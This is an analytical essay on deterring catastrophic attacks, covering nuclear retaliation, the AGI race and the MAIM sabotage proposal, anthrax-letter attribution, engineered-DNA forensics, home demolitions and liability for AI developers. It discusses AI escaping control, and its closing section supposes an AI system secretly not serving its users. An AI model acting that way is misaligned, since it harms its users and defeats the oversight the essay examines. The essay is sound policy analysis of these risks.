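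The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, because these are separate acts. But in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) he called the application to real nuclear weapons "completely bogus". The leaders in Kavka's argument know that retaliation would be useless, and Lewis thought that no real commander could know this. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country was left or what weapons the enemy still had in reserve. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war, but it might also achieve nothing or provoke another attack.

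A president can therefore sincerely intend only to retaliate if it seems right at the time. Lewis thought this intention was more than enough to deter an enemy, who would also have to worry that an angry president might do worse than he had planned. He noted that the United States had deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was tiny by the standards of 1984.

This answer is convincing for a war between large states, where something would probably survive. It is weaker for the worst harms, because the more complete and obvious the destruction, the less a commander could hope to save by retaliating.

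### Leaving retaliation to someone else

If a rival doubts that a nation's leaders would retaliate, the leaders can give the decision to people known to be eager for revenge, or to machines that retaliate automatically. Kavka took both options from earlier writers on strategy. One of them, Thomas Schelling, had noted that being irrational or having fewer options can help to deter someone. A small country may prevent an invasion if everyone knows that it would fight to the last, even though fighting would be suicidal.

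The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a system designed in the 1970s that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders. American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984, in which two long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart. Commenting on a later account of the system, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that it was less automatic than the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove* because it left the launch to a man in a hidden bunker, who could have refused.

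Automatic retaliation makes a threat more believable by removing the chance to reconsider, but that also makes it dangerous. The center warned that a fully integrated system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. A system also deters only people who know it exists, and the Soviet government kept this system secret. The secrecy makes more sense if the system's main purpose was to ensure that the Soviet Union could still use its arsenal after a surprise attack.

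No arrangement of this kind helps against an attacker who would accept any retaliation, however certain.

### Striking the punisher first

An attacker who fears punishment may try to destroy whoever would inflict it. Nuclear states guard against this with second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then hit back. Bostrom reports that strategists commonly think relations between the superpowers became more stable once both had reasonably secure second-strike forces, by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans had put much more emphasis on striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis.

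Submarines helped most, because an attacker had almost no chance of finding and sinking all of them at once. The United States also briefly kept bombers in the air around the clock, but this was very expensive and made accidents more likely. With enough hardened silos, some missiles would survive an attack, but that many missiles would also give their owner the means to strike first.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other weapons over a much wider area, and nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first might then have annihilated the other and escaped almost unharmed. He calls this scenario "safe first strike".

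A safe first strike differs from easy nukes in who does the damage. If only one leader in a million would want to start a nuclear war, it is fairly safe for a handful of governments to have the weapons. It is less safe when ordinary leaders, who love their countries and want to live, have good reason to attack before the other side does. Such leaders could still be deterred in principle, because they would care very much about retaliation if they expected any.

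### The price of a first strike

Tan gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile. Let V be the value of victory to the attacker, I the cost of launching the strike, and D the damage the attacker suffers if the other side retaliates. The chance that the strike disarms the other side before it can retaliate is π. (This is not the number pi.) The attacker wins V if the strike works, suffers D if it does not, and pays I in both cases. If waiting is worth zero, the attacker breaks even when:

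πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Solving for V gives the smallest prize that would justify the strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The table sets I at 1 and shows V* for two levels of damage.

| Chance of disarming the other side (π) | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 |

A country whose forces are easy to destroy gains little by making them more powerful. If its rival has a 90 per cent chance of disarming it, doubling the damage it could do only raises the prize the rival would need to justify an attack from 12 to 23. Hiding enough weapons to cut that chance to 50 per cent would instead raise the prize to 102.

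The formula assumes that a state is safe as long as it waits. If its leaders fear that the other side will strike first, waiting is also risky. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of disarming the other side, and D is 100. Attacking then has an expected loss of 11, with 1 from the strike and 10 from the risk of retaliation. Waiting has the same expected loss if they see an 11 per cent chance that it will bring an attack with a loss of 100. They would then break even by attacking for no prize. Two governments that both want peace could reach this point through fear of each other.

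### A race that no second strike restrains

Tan contrasts nuclear deterrence with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can, and argues that a second strike could not restrain this race. If the winner's AGI does what the winner wants, the winner will dominate the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. If the AGI escapes control and ruins the world, the loser suffers as much as the winner, so holding back did not make the loser any safer.

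The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a state launches first or lets its rival do so, and it doesn't affect the choice between the two. Suppose the prize is worth 50, launching an AGI is worth −1, ruin is worth −100 to each side, and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. A state that launches first can expect 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 − 1, or −26. If its rival launches first, it can expect −50. Launching first is better by 24, although both states would be better off if neither launched. If ruin were worth −1,000, the results would be −476 and −500, and the difference would still be 24.

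Tan concludes that the size of the disaster, D, does not deter anyone in the AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a larger D always makes a first strike less attractive.

That conclusion depends on each state believing that its rival will launch an equally risky system if it doesn't. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can settle into lasting restraint if the harm from a failed AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once it is under way. But if a state could stop its rival from launching, his comparison would fail even during a race.

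### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this. They expected states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

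The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on acting first rather than on retaliation. Acting first suits a race whose winner nobody could punish. They consider the threat of sabotage realistic because leading AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most AI companies have weak security.

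The threat deters mainly by denial, so in principle it could stop even a government that would accept any punishment. But states would have to carry it out before the project succeeds, and critics doubt they would know when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at the point where thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

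Outsiders would also have to see those steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal understates this difficulty. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections show months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would be long enough to respond. They add that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

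MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI projects. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and carry on. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. In the war games the critique describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

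Delay may not be enough to deter a government when the possible gain is enormous. If a project costs 1 unit and could gain 1,000, a government that weighs only the expected gain will attempt it unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping it. A cautious government might give up sooner, as MIRI acknowledges. To deter a less cautious one, the saboteurs would have to threaten things it values apart from its AI project, which would be deterrence by punishment and carry a greater danger of war.

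Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and his colleagues. The objection is that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a good argument for using sabotage to buy time, but it does not show that the threat would deter anyone.

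Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear view of what the other side is doing and a reliable way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because it does not rely on retaliation. They are right, since a government may abandon a project that keeps failing even if it never learns who is responsible. But the lack of a clear view is still a problem, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed.

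MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, though the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Both versions work only while dangerous projects need a lot of equipment. The five people in Bostrom's example, who make a biological weapon in a year, would have very little that a foreign government could monitor or bomb.

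## Finding hidden attackers and threatening those around them

To deter more people through punishment, a government can raise either factor in p × S. It can raise p by getting better at establishing who carried out an attack (attribution). If an attacker's own life and freedom are already at stake, the government can raise S only by threatening something else he cares about, such as his backers, his family or his cause.

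### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The notes inside carried the date of the 11 September attacks and praised Allah. In the early years of the case, investigators did not know whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person.

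According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the search for the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters lasted seven years and took more than 600,000 hours of investigators' time, including over 10,000 interviews on six continents. Finding the street mailbox the sender had used took nearly a year, because 625 boxes fed the sorting centre named in the postmark and the FBI had to swab almost all of them. A trace of human DNA on one envelope came from an FBI laboratory technician.

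In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Hatfill was innocent. Laboratories had to develop new genetic tests for the case, and by 2007 these had convinced investigators that the spores descended from a single flask at the institute, to which Hatfill had never had access. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, had made and looked after the flask's contents. In July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, Ivins took a fatal overdose. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case.

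No jury tested that conclusion, and outside reviewers found the science behind it weaker than the department had said. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The council took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

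Congress's auditors reached a similar conclusion about the methods. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI's four contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, but had worked without a common framework, and that one had skipped a verification step. The Associated Press' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) noted that many of Ivins's co-workers were among those still debating whether he could have made and mailed the spores. In a statement quoted in PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, the FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. It also had evidence that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he had not done before and could not explain.

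If the Department of Justice was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he could probably have been deterred. It thought he was afraid that the government would end the anthrax vaccine programme to which he had given more than 20 years, and the programme did revive after the attacks. He could enjoy that result only if nobody found him out. Whoever sent the letters also tried hard to make them look like the work of Islamist terrorists. A sender who was certain of being arrested might never have posted them. But the department also said Ivins had profound mental health problems, so it is unclear how carefully he weighed the risk.

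The case also shows how an attacker can be identified and still lose less than the law threatens. Delay weakens the threat, because someone who gives each future year 10 per cent less weight than the one before would count a punishment seven years away as a little less than half as bad as an immediate one. Suicide also limits it. A person who would rather die than go to prison can kill himself when the police close in, so a life sentence deters him no more than the prospect of death would.

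### How often investigators trace terrorist attacks

Seven years is unusually long for an attack of this importance. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Lieber and Press used a decade of terrorist incidents to ask whether a state could secretly give a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group and escape retaliation. The incidents came from the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks around the world. Investigators traced the deadlier attacks much more often:

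| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

Once investigators know which group carried out an attack, they have only a short list of possible sponsors. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief, points out that few countries sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government willing to give a group a nuclear weapon would also want a partner it had trusted for years, and intelligence agencies would already know about such a partnership.

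Lieber and Press conclude that giving a bomb to terrorists would be as suicidal for a government as using the bomb itself. Their best argument is that a leader would use terrorists only in the hope of staying hidden, since one who did not care about retaliation could launch the weapon himself. The leaders who might be tempted are therefore the ones whom good attribution can deter.

A leader might stand to lose everything he values if he were found out, a loss we can score as 100. If he sees a 73 per cent chance of being traced, he will attack only if the attack is worth more than 73 to him. At 97 per cent, it would have to be worth more than 97. Raising the chance from 73 to 97 per cent therefore deters leaders who value the attack at between 73 and 97, but makes no difference to one who values it at 150.

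The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supported building the best possible methods for tracing nuclear material, but considered it uncertain whether they would deter attacks. A victim might also hesitate to retaliate without complete proof. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, Lieber and Press answer this concern with a hypothetical case in which Hezbollah bombs Israel with weapons that Israel suspects came from Iran. They find it hard to imagine that lingering doubts would stop Israel from retaliating harshly.

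They are probably right about that, but a government that retaliates on suspicion may punish the wrong country. Hatfill's experience shows how easily investigators can suspect the wrong person. They later cleared him, but clearing a country after bombing it would not undo the damage. Potential sponsors also have less reason to hold back if they think they might be blamed whatever they do.

In *Article Review 25*, Leah (2013) found the argument convincing but noted that it assumes the nuclear material would come from a state. It could instead come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Retaliation against Pakistan might not worry a smuggler much.

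The gap is wider for a lone attacker with a technology that needs no state support. The Belfer Center brief attributes the high tracing rates more to everyday intelligence work, such as intercepted phone calls, informants and tips from allies, than to laboratory science. An attacker who tells nobody his plans leaves the police no calls to intercept and no accomplice to recruit as an informant. Terrorist groups also often claim their attacks because they want credit, whereas someone with no political goal may prefer to stay unknown.

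The figures also come mostly from bombings and shootings, which are obvious at once, whereas a disease may spread for weeks before anyone suspects a crime. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, doctors at first mistook some victims' skin infections for spider bites.

### Tracing an engineered organism to its maker

Genetic analysis could help identify an attacker who leaves no other trail. Anyone who engineers an organism makes many choices about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, and laboratories develop habits in making these choices. Researchers have trained software to recognise these habits in plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA that genetic engineers routinely use and often share through Addgene, a public repository.

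The first neural network for genetic engineering attribution identified the correct laboratory 48 per cent of the time, according to *Identifying widespread and recurrent variants of genetic parts to improve annotation*. Alley and colleagues (2020) raised this to 70 per cent among more than 1,300 laboratories in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*.

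A public competition then produced a much larger gain. In it, 299 teams tried to match plasmids to the laboratories that made them (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*). The best team's first guess was right 81.9 per cent of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right laboratory 94.9 per cent of the time. The organisers raised first-guess accuracy to 83.1 per cent by combining the four winning entries.

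The software is less useful for ruling laboratories out. To be 99 per cent sure of including the right one, the combined system had to list 177 of the 1,314 possible answers. Most of the winning entries also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so an investigator could not take them at face value. Crook and colleagues call the competition a highly simplified version of the real problem, since every plasmid came from a tidy database of similar sequences with known makers.

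Three years later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) still cited the 81.9 per cent figure, but explained why accuracy would fall in a real attack. Few engineered pathogen genomes are public, so there is little data to train the software on. Secret laboratories and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the repositories. For secret laboratories, the article suggests identifying the country instead. One system identified the country with over 75 per cent accuracy across 33 countries. Some methods of engineering also leave no detectable trace, and a sophisticated attacker might plant false clues.

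Before investigators can look for a maker, they have to know that somebody engineered the organism. In *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures*, Adler, Bader and colleagues (2024) blind-tested a system called GUARDIAN on 100 samples, 60 of which contained inserted DNA. It correctly flagged 37 of the 60 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 40. Assuming, optimistically, that this success rate and the competition's 83 per cent both applied to a real attack, investigators would succeed at both steps only about half the time.

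A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is low for a single suspicious outbreak but a serious problem for routine screening. If one sample in 1,000 were engineered, screening 1,000 samples would produce about 50 false alarms and have a 62 per cent chance of detecting the engineered one.

The newest work tries to put a signature in the DNA deliberately. Some AI models now write DNA sequences, and their developers could make them leave a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, in everything they write. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) added such a mark to the output of two models. For each model, the detector found the mark in all 3,088 test sequences that carried it, even after one letter of the DNA was changed, added or removed. Its false alarm rate on ordinary sequences was below 0.85 per cent, with 95 per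 cent confidence. *Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced a mark that carries over from the DNA to the protein made from it.

Those numbers are far better than any reported for unmarked DNA. But a watermark helps only if the developer adds it, and it identifies only the model, so investigators would still need the company's records to find the user. Provatas and colleagues tested the watermark against random changes but not against deliberate attempts to remove it. It should work best against careless attackers and against legitimate laboratories that don't want to admit to an accident.

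Even perfect tracing would usually lead to a laboratory rather than a person. The anthrax investigators had identified a specific flask by 2007, but they still had to rule out everyone else with access to it by checking alibis, notebooks and emails. Someone who works alone at home and has never deposited a sequence would not be in the database.

### Whom better attribution can deter

Attribution works best against governments, because they have territory and leaders to lose, they cannot flee, and few of them would be suspects. It should also deter extortionists, and scientists who want to continue their careers. All of these attackers would be relying, reasonably, on the chance of staying hidden, and a defending government can reduce that chance. It also has to let them know that it has done so, which is why Lieber and Press want American officials to stop complaining in public about gaps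 in their forensic methods.

The ability to identify attackers does not directly deter people who would act even if they were sure to be caught, though it may scare off anyone whose help they need. Investigators easily identified the Germanwings co-pilot and the Palm Springs bomber.

### Threatening the people an attacker depends on

In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued that governments can deter some members of terrorist groups, disputing the common view that terrorists cannot be deterred because they are irrational, too committed, or impossible to find. Their reason was that members do different jobs and want different things. The bomber may be ready to die, but the man who pays for the bomb usually has a business, a family and a comfortable house, which a government can threaten to take away.

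They also argued that a government can threaten a group's political goals. Members who are willing to die for a homeland still have a reason to avoid attacks that would make it harder to achieve. Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines, which wanted self-rule for the region's Muslims. The group had links with allies of al-Qaeda, and it had a reason to cut those links because keeping them risked American hostility and the loss of a peace settlement.

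Such a threat works only if the government is willing to hold back when the group complies. If the Front had expected the Americans to attack it anyway, it would have gained nothing by cutting ties with its dangerous associates. The same reasoning applies to a murderer who already faces the maximum sentence.

Alex Wilner developed the idea further in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011). He observed that leaders who send out suicide bombers seldom volunteer for suicide missions themselves, which suggests that threatening their lives may deter them. His earlier research on Afghanistan found that the Taliban's attacks became less professional after its commanders were killed. This is good evidence that killing commanders disrupts a group, but weaker evidence of deterrence, since the decline could simply reflect the loss of people who knew how to organise attacks.

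Wilner added that governments can attack the justification for violence, which he called delegitimisation. A bomber who expects to become a martyr may hesitate if clerics he respects say that killing civilians is a sin. This works on G, what the attacker thinks he will gain, instead of S, so in principle it could deter someone who has accepted every possible punishment.

A 2008 Hoover Institution essay went furthest, proposing that after a catastrophic attack the United States should retaliate against anyone whose "material support, cooperation, complicity, or gross negligence" had made the attack possible. Penalties would range from confiscating property to military action. The essay's example was the part of Pakistan where al-Qaeda's leaders were then thought to be hiding. Many people there knew something about them, but feared or liked al-Qaeda more than they feared the Americans. The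 threat of retaliation was meant to make them fear the Americans more.

It also claimed that finding the people behind an attack has an advantage over prevention, because investigators can take as long as they need, while intelligence officers must be right before the attack happens. That is true, and the anthrax investigators took seven years. But a nervous financier has less to worry about when the search is slower and less certain.

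The weakest part of the proposal is the threat against the negligent. A villager who reports al-Qaeda may be murdered for it within a week, while American retaliation is a distant possibility that depends on an attack he may know nothing about. The essay concedes that such people would need protection before they could be expected to help, and that broad retaliation could push undecided people towards the terrorists. But it predicts that the policy would discourage far more hostility than it creates.

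Most of these threats would add little deterrence against a plot to end civilization. A financier who understood the plan would know that it would kill him and his children too, and no government could threaten him with much worse. Threats would be most useful against people who help without asking questions, because a financier who didn't understand the plan might then ask what his money was for.

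A lone actor has no financier, recruiter or commander. Someone like the Palm Springs bomber, whose beliefs were largely his own, also has no clergy whose condemnation would trouble him and no homeland that a government could threaten. The people around him are more likely to be relatives, doctors, employers and suppliers, and threatening them can backfire. Heavy legal penalties for failing to report a dangerous pilot might have led one of the Germanwings co-pilot's doctors to warn the airline, but they might instead have led the co-pilot to stop seeing doctors.

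### Demolishing attackers' homes

The best evidence on threats to people an attacker leaves behind comes from Israel. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished the family homes of suicide bombers and of people who had helped organise attacks, as punishment. It also demolished houses as a precaution because of where they stood, for example when gunmen could use them for cover. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor compared the two kinds of demolition in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015).

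They combined records of the demolitions with data on every suicide attack of the uprising, including where each attacker came from. They could then check whether a district produced fewer suicide attackers after the army demolished houses there, compared with other districts and with the same district at other times.

| Type of demolition | Why the army chose the house | Change in suicide attackers from an average district |
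|---|---|---|
| Punitive | A resident had carried out or organised an attack | About 12% fewer |
| Precautionary | Its location | About 49% more |

Each figure is the effect of increasing demolitions by one standard deviation, a measure of how much their number typically varied. The reduction after punitive demolitions came quickly but faded with time and distance.

The 12 per cent is hard to explain if suicide bombers, whom prison cannot deter, have nothing to lose. Most likely, the threat worked because some of them cared what happened to their parents, so S was above zero even though they expected to be dead. Their relatives may also have acted, because a father who stands to lose his house has a strong reason to watch his son closely or to tell somebody.

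But the effect was small and brief, and precautionary demolitions had an opposite effect four times as large. The army chose those houses for their location, so the Palestinians who lived in them had done nothing to cause the demolitions and could not have prevented them. A penalty that people suffer whether or not they attack deters no one and gives them a new grievance. The army would need to be very good at choosing the right houses for the policy to do more good than harm. An Israeli military committee concluded in 2005 that punitive demolitions had not been worth the hatred they caused. The government stopped them but resumed them in 2014.

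Demolishing the family home is also open to a strong objection on principle, because it punishes parents for their dead son's crime. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation, prohibits collective penalties and punishing anyone for an offence they did not personally commit. Israel's Supreme Court has repeatedly allowed the demolitions on the grounds that they are meant to deter future attackers, not to punish the family. But if that purpose were enough to justify them, a state could do almost anything to innocent people as long as it hoped to deter someone else.

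Threatening to demolish the family home is unlikely to deter the people who might destroy a city. If someone wants to kill everybody, his family will be among the dead, so a threat to their house won't stop him. The threat would also fail against a man who has no family or hates the one he has. This weakens the defense that demolishing a house is a small harm if it prevents a massacre.

### When recruits are easy to replace

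In *The Market for Martyrs* (2006), the economist Laurence Iannaccone treats suicide attacks as a market in which volunteers supply their lives and organisations that want such attacks provide the demand. He argues that the attacks are rare because few organisations can gain from them, not because few people are willing to die. An organisation needs only a handful of volunteers a year, and many more people might agree, so if a harsh threat frightens one away, the recruiter can ask another.

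He therefore expects threats against the attackers themselves to achieve little. Governments would do better to change the conditions that make suicide attacks worthwhile for an organisation, for example by giving its supporters other ways to get what it offers them.

The house demolition study only partly supports him. If recruits had been perfectly replaceable, punitive demolitions would have made no difference even for a month. The effect did fade, though, as one would expect if recruiters needed a little time to find someone else.

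Iannaccone's argument treats organisations as the scarce ingredient in an attack, so it is reassuring only about catastrophes that take an organisation to cause. A political organisation usually wants to survive and win, and governments can threaten both. When one person can do the whole job, the person who wants the attack also carries it out. Nobody had to recruit the Germanwings co-pilot, and changing an organisation's incentives would not have stopped him.

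### Making an attack look hopeless

Deterrence by denial avoids several of these problems because a government only has to convince the attacker that he will probably fail. It does not need to know who he is or hurt his relatives.

The decision rule needs one change to show how this works. Let q be the chance of success as the attacker sees it. He gets G only if the attack succeeds, but he risks punishment either way, so he acts when:

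q × G > p × S

He therefore holds back whenever q is less than (p × S) / G. The table applies this to the ideologue from the earlier example, who values the result at 150.

| What he expects to lose by trying (p × S) | He acts if his chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the top row, a defence that stops just one attack in three is enough to make the attacker give up, but in the bottom row he is deterred only by a defence he thinks is perfect. Denial deters by making an attack look like a bad gamble, and someone who loses nothing by failing isn't risking anything. People who can't be deterred by punishment because they have nothing to lose are therefore also the hardest to deter by denial.

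One can object that every attacker has something to lose. An attack takes money and months of work, and someone who intends to die in it gets only one attempt. If he thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding today and could have a 50 per cent chance next year, he should wait. Organisations care about failure even more, because a botched attack wastes trained people and makes the group look foolish.

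This is a good reason to expect denial to deter ideologues, who want a particular result. Waiting also gives the police more time to find them, and it gives people whose despair is temporary a chance to recover. The objection is much less convincing for someone who mainly wants to die, since he gets that even if the attack fails. It also doesn't apply to someone who just wants to see what would happen and can try from his bedroom at almost no cost.

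An attacker who finds one target well defended may choose another. When American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The detectors were still worth installing, if only because hostage-takers on the ground cannot crash an aircraft. Such a defense would be less worthwhile if every alternative were as destructive as the attack it replaced, and more general technologies offer attackers more alternatives.

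Denial also depends on what attackers believe about the defences. A secret defence deters nobody, but a government that describes its defences in detail may help someone find the gaps. Attackers may also be overconfident, particularly if they believe God is on their side.

Defence has a great advantage over a threat of punishment because it can work without deterring anyone. If a vaccine already protects a population, an attacker who releases the disease anyway will fail. The Hoover Institution essay rejects relying on defence because, against weapons this destructive, it would have to be perfect. But the essay's own remedy would have to be perfect too, since a single undeterred attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

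A defence against 100 undeterred attackers would have to cut each attacker's chance of success to about one in 10,000 to keep the chance that any of them succeeds to 1 per cent. It would have to do this for every method they might choose.

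## Developers and AI systems

A company that builds a dangerous technology normally does not want to cause a catastrophe. Courts can also punish it much more easily than a lone attacker, because it has a known location, assets and managers who want to keep their jobs. But it can still risk causing far more harm than it could pay for.

When a company hurts people by accident, the law relies mainly on liability, which makes the company pay for the damage and so gives it a reason to be careful. Lawyers call someone who could not pay for the harm they might cause "judgment-proof", because a court cannot take money they do not have.

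### Liability beyond a company's assets

For someone who owns $30,000, an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 is no worse than one that makes him liable for $30,000, since either takes everything he has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such people behave. An injurer in the model weighs the cost of taking care against the payments it is likely to save him. The less he owns, the less care he takes, and if he owns little enough he takes none. He may also take up an activity he would avoid if he had to bear its full cost. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

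Suppose a technology firm has the same $100 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A court could take at most $100 million, so the firm's expected liability is at most $100,000 a year.

A precaution that halved the risk would spare the public an average of $500 million a year. It would save the firm only $50,000, so a firm that cared about nothing but its finances would not pay $60,000 for it. Larger firms have more to lose:

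| Firm's assets | Expected liability per year | Most it would pay each year to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

Only in the last row does the firm have as much reason to be careful as the public would want.

The figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the other main rule, negligence, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that negligence works better on people who cannot pay in full. Suppose the precaution costs $80,000 a year and courts would accept it as sufficient care. Under strict liability, the $100 million firm does not buy it, because it reduces the firm's expected liability by only $50,000. Under negligence, the firm buys it, because it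 removes the whole $100,000 of expected liability. But if the precaution cost $1 million, the firm would not buy it under either rule, even though it would still be well worth the money to the public.

Shavell also considered criminal penalties, since someone with few assets may still fear prison. The threat of prison could influence the managers of the $100 million firm, who could lose their freedom as well as the firm's money. Managers might also hold back because a large enough disaster would kill them too. However, a manager willing to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for a great fortune would impose the same risk on everyone else.

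### Compulsory insurance

Many governments make drivers and hazardous-waste carriers prove they could pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two such requirements. A government can bar anyone who owns less than a set amount from the activity, or it can let people make up the difference with insurance.

In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a fair premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If insurers can see how careful he is, they will charge him less for taking precautions. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability if he had no insurance.

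Insurance tends to make a developer less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions it takes, because the insurer will pay for the harm. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured injurer whose premium does not depend on his conduct takes no care at all. Shavell thought an insurer might struggle to tell how well a nuclear plant had trained its operators. The safety of a new AI model would probably be at least as hard for an insurer to judge.

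For the $100 million firm, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, ten times what it owns. Requiring full cover would close the firm, which is the right result if its work is worth less to society than the risk. But no insurer could keep a promise to pay $1 trillion. An insurer with $50 billion would be judgment-proof too, and because it could lose no more than that, a premium of $50 million a year would cover its expected loss. The firm would then pay 500 times its expected liability without insurance, but only a twentieth of the expected harm.

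A minimum asset rule would keep out the firms with the least to lose without making the remaining ones more careful. It would also exclude some firms whose work was worth the risk, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A minimum of $1 trillion would leave hardly any companies in business.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before one happens, through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual losses.

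*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article by Weil in Noema, describes a case in which an AI system does limited harm that reveals it was not really serving its users, so its owner shuts it down or reprograms it. Ordinary damages would cover only the limited harm. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same fault could have caused. If the developer faced liability only after the catastrophe, Weil argues, it would have no financial reason to avoid killing more than a million people, because killing a million would already bankrupt it.

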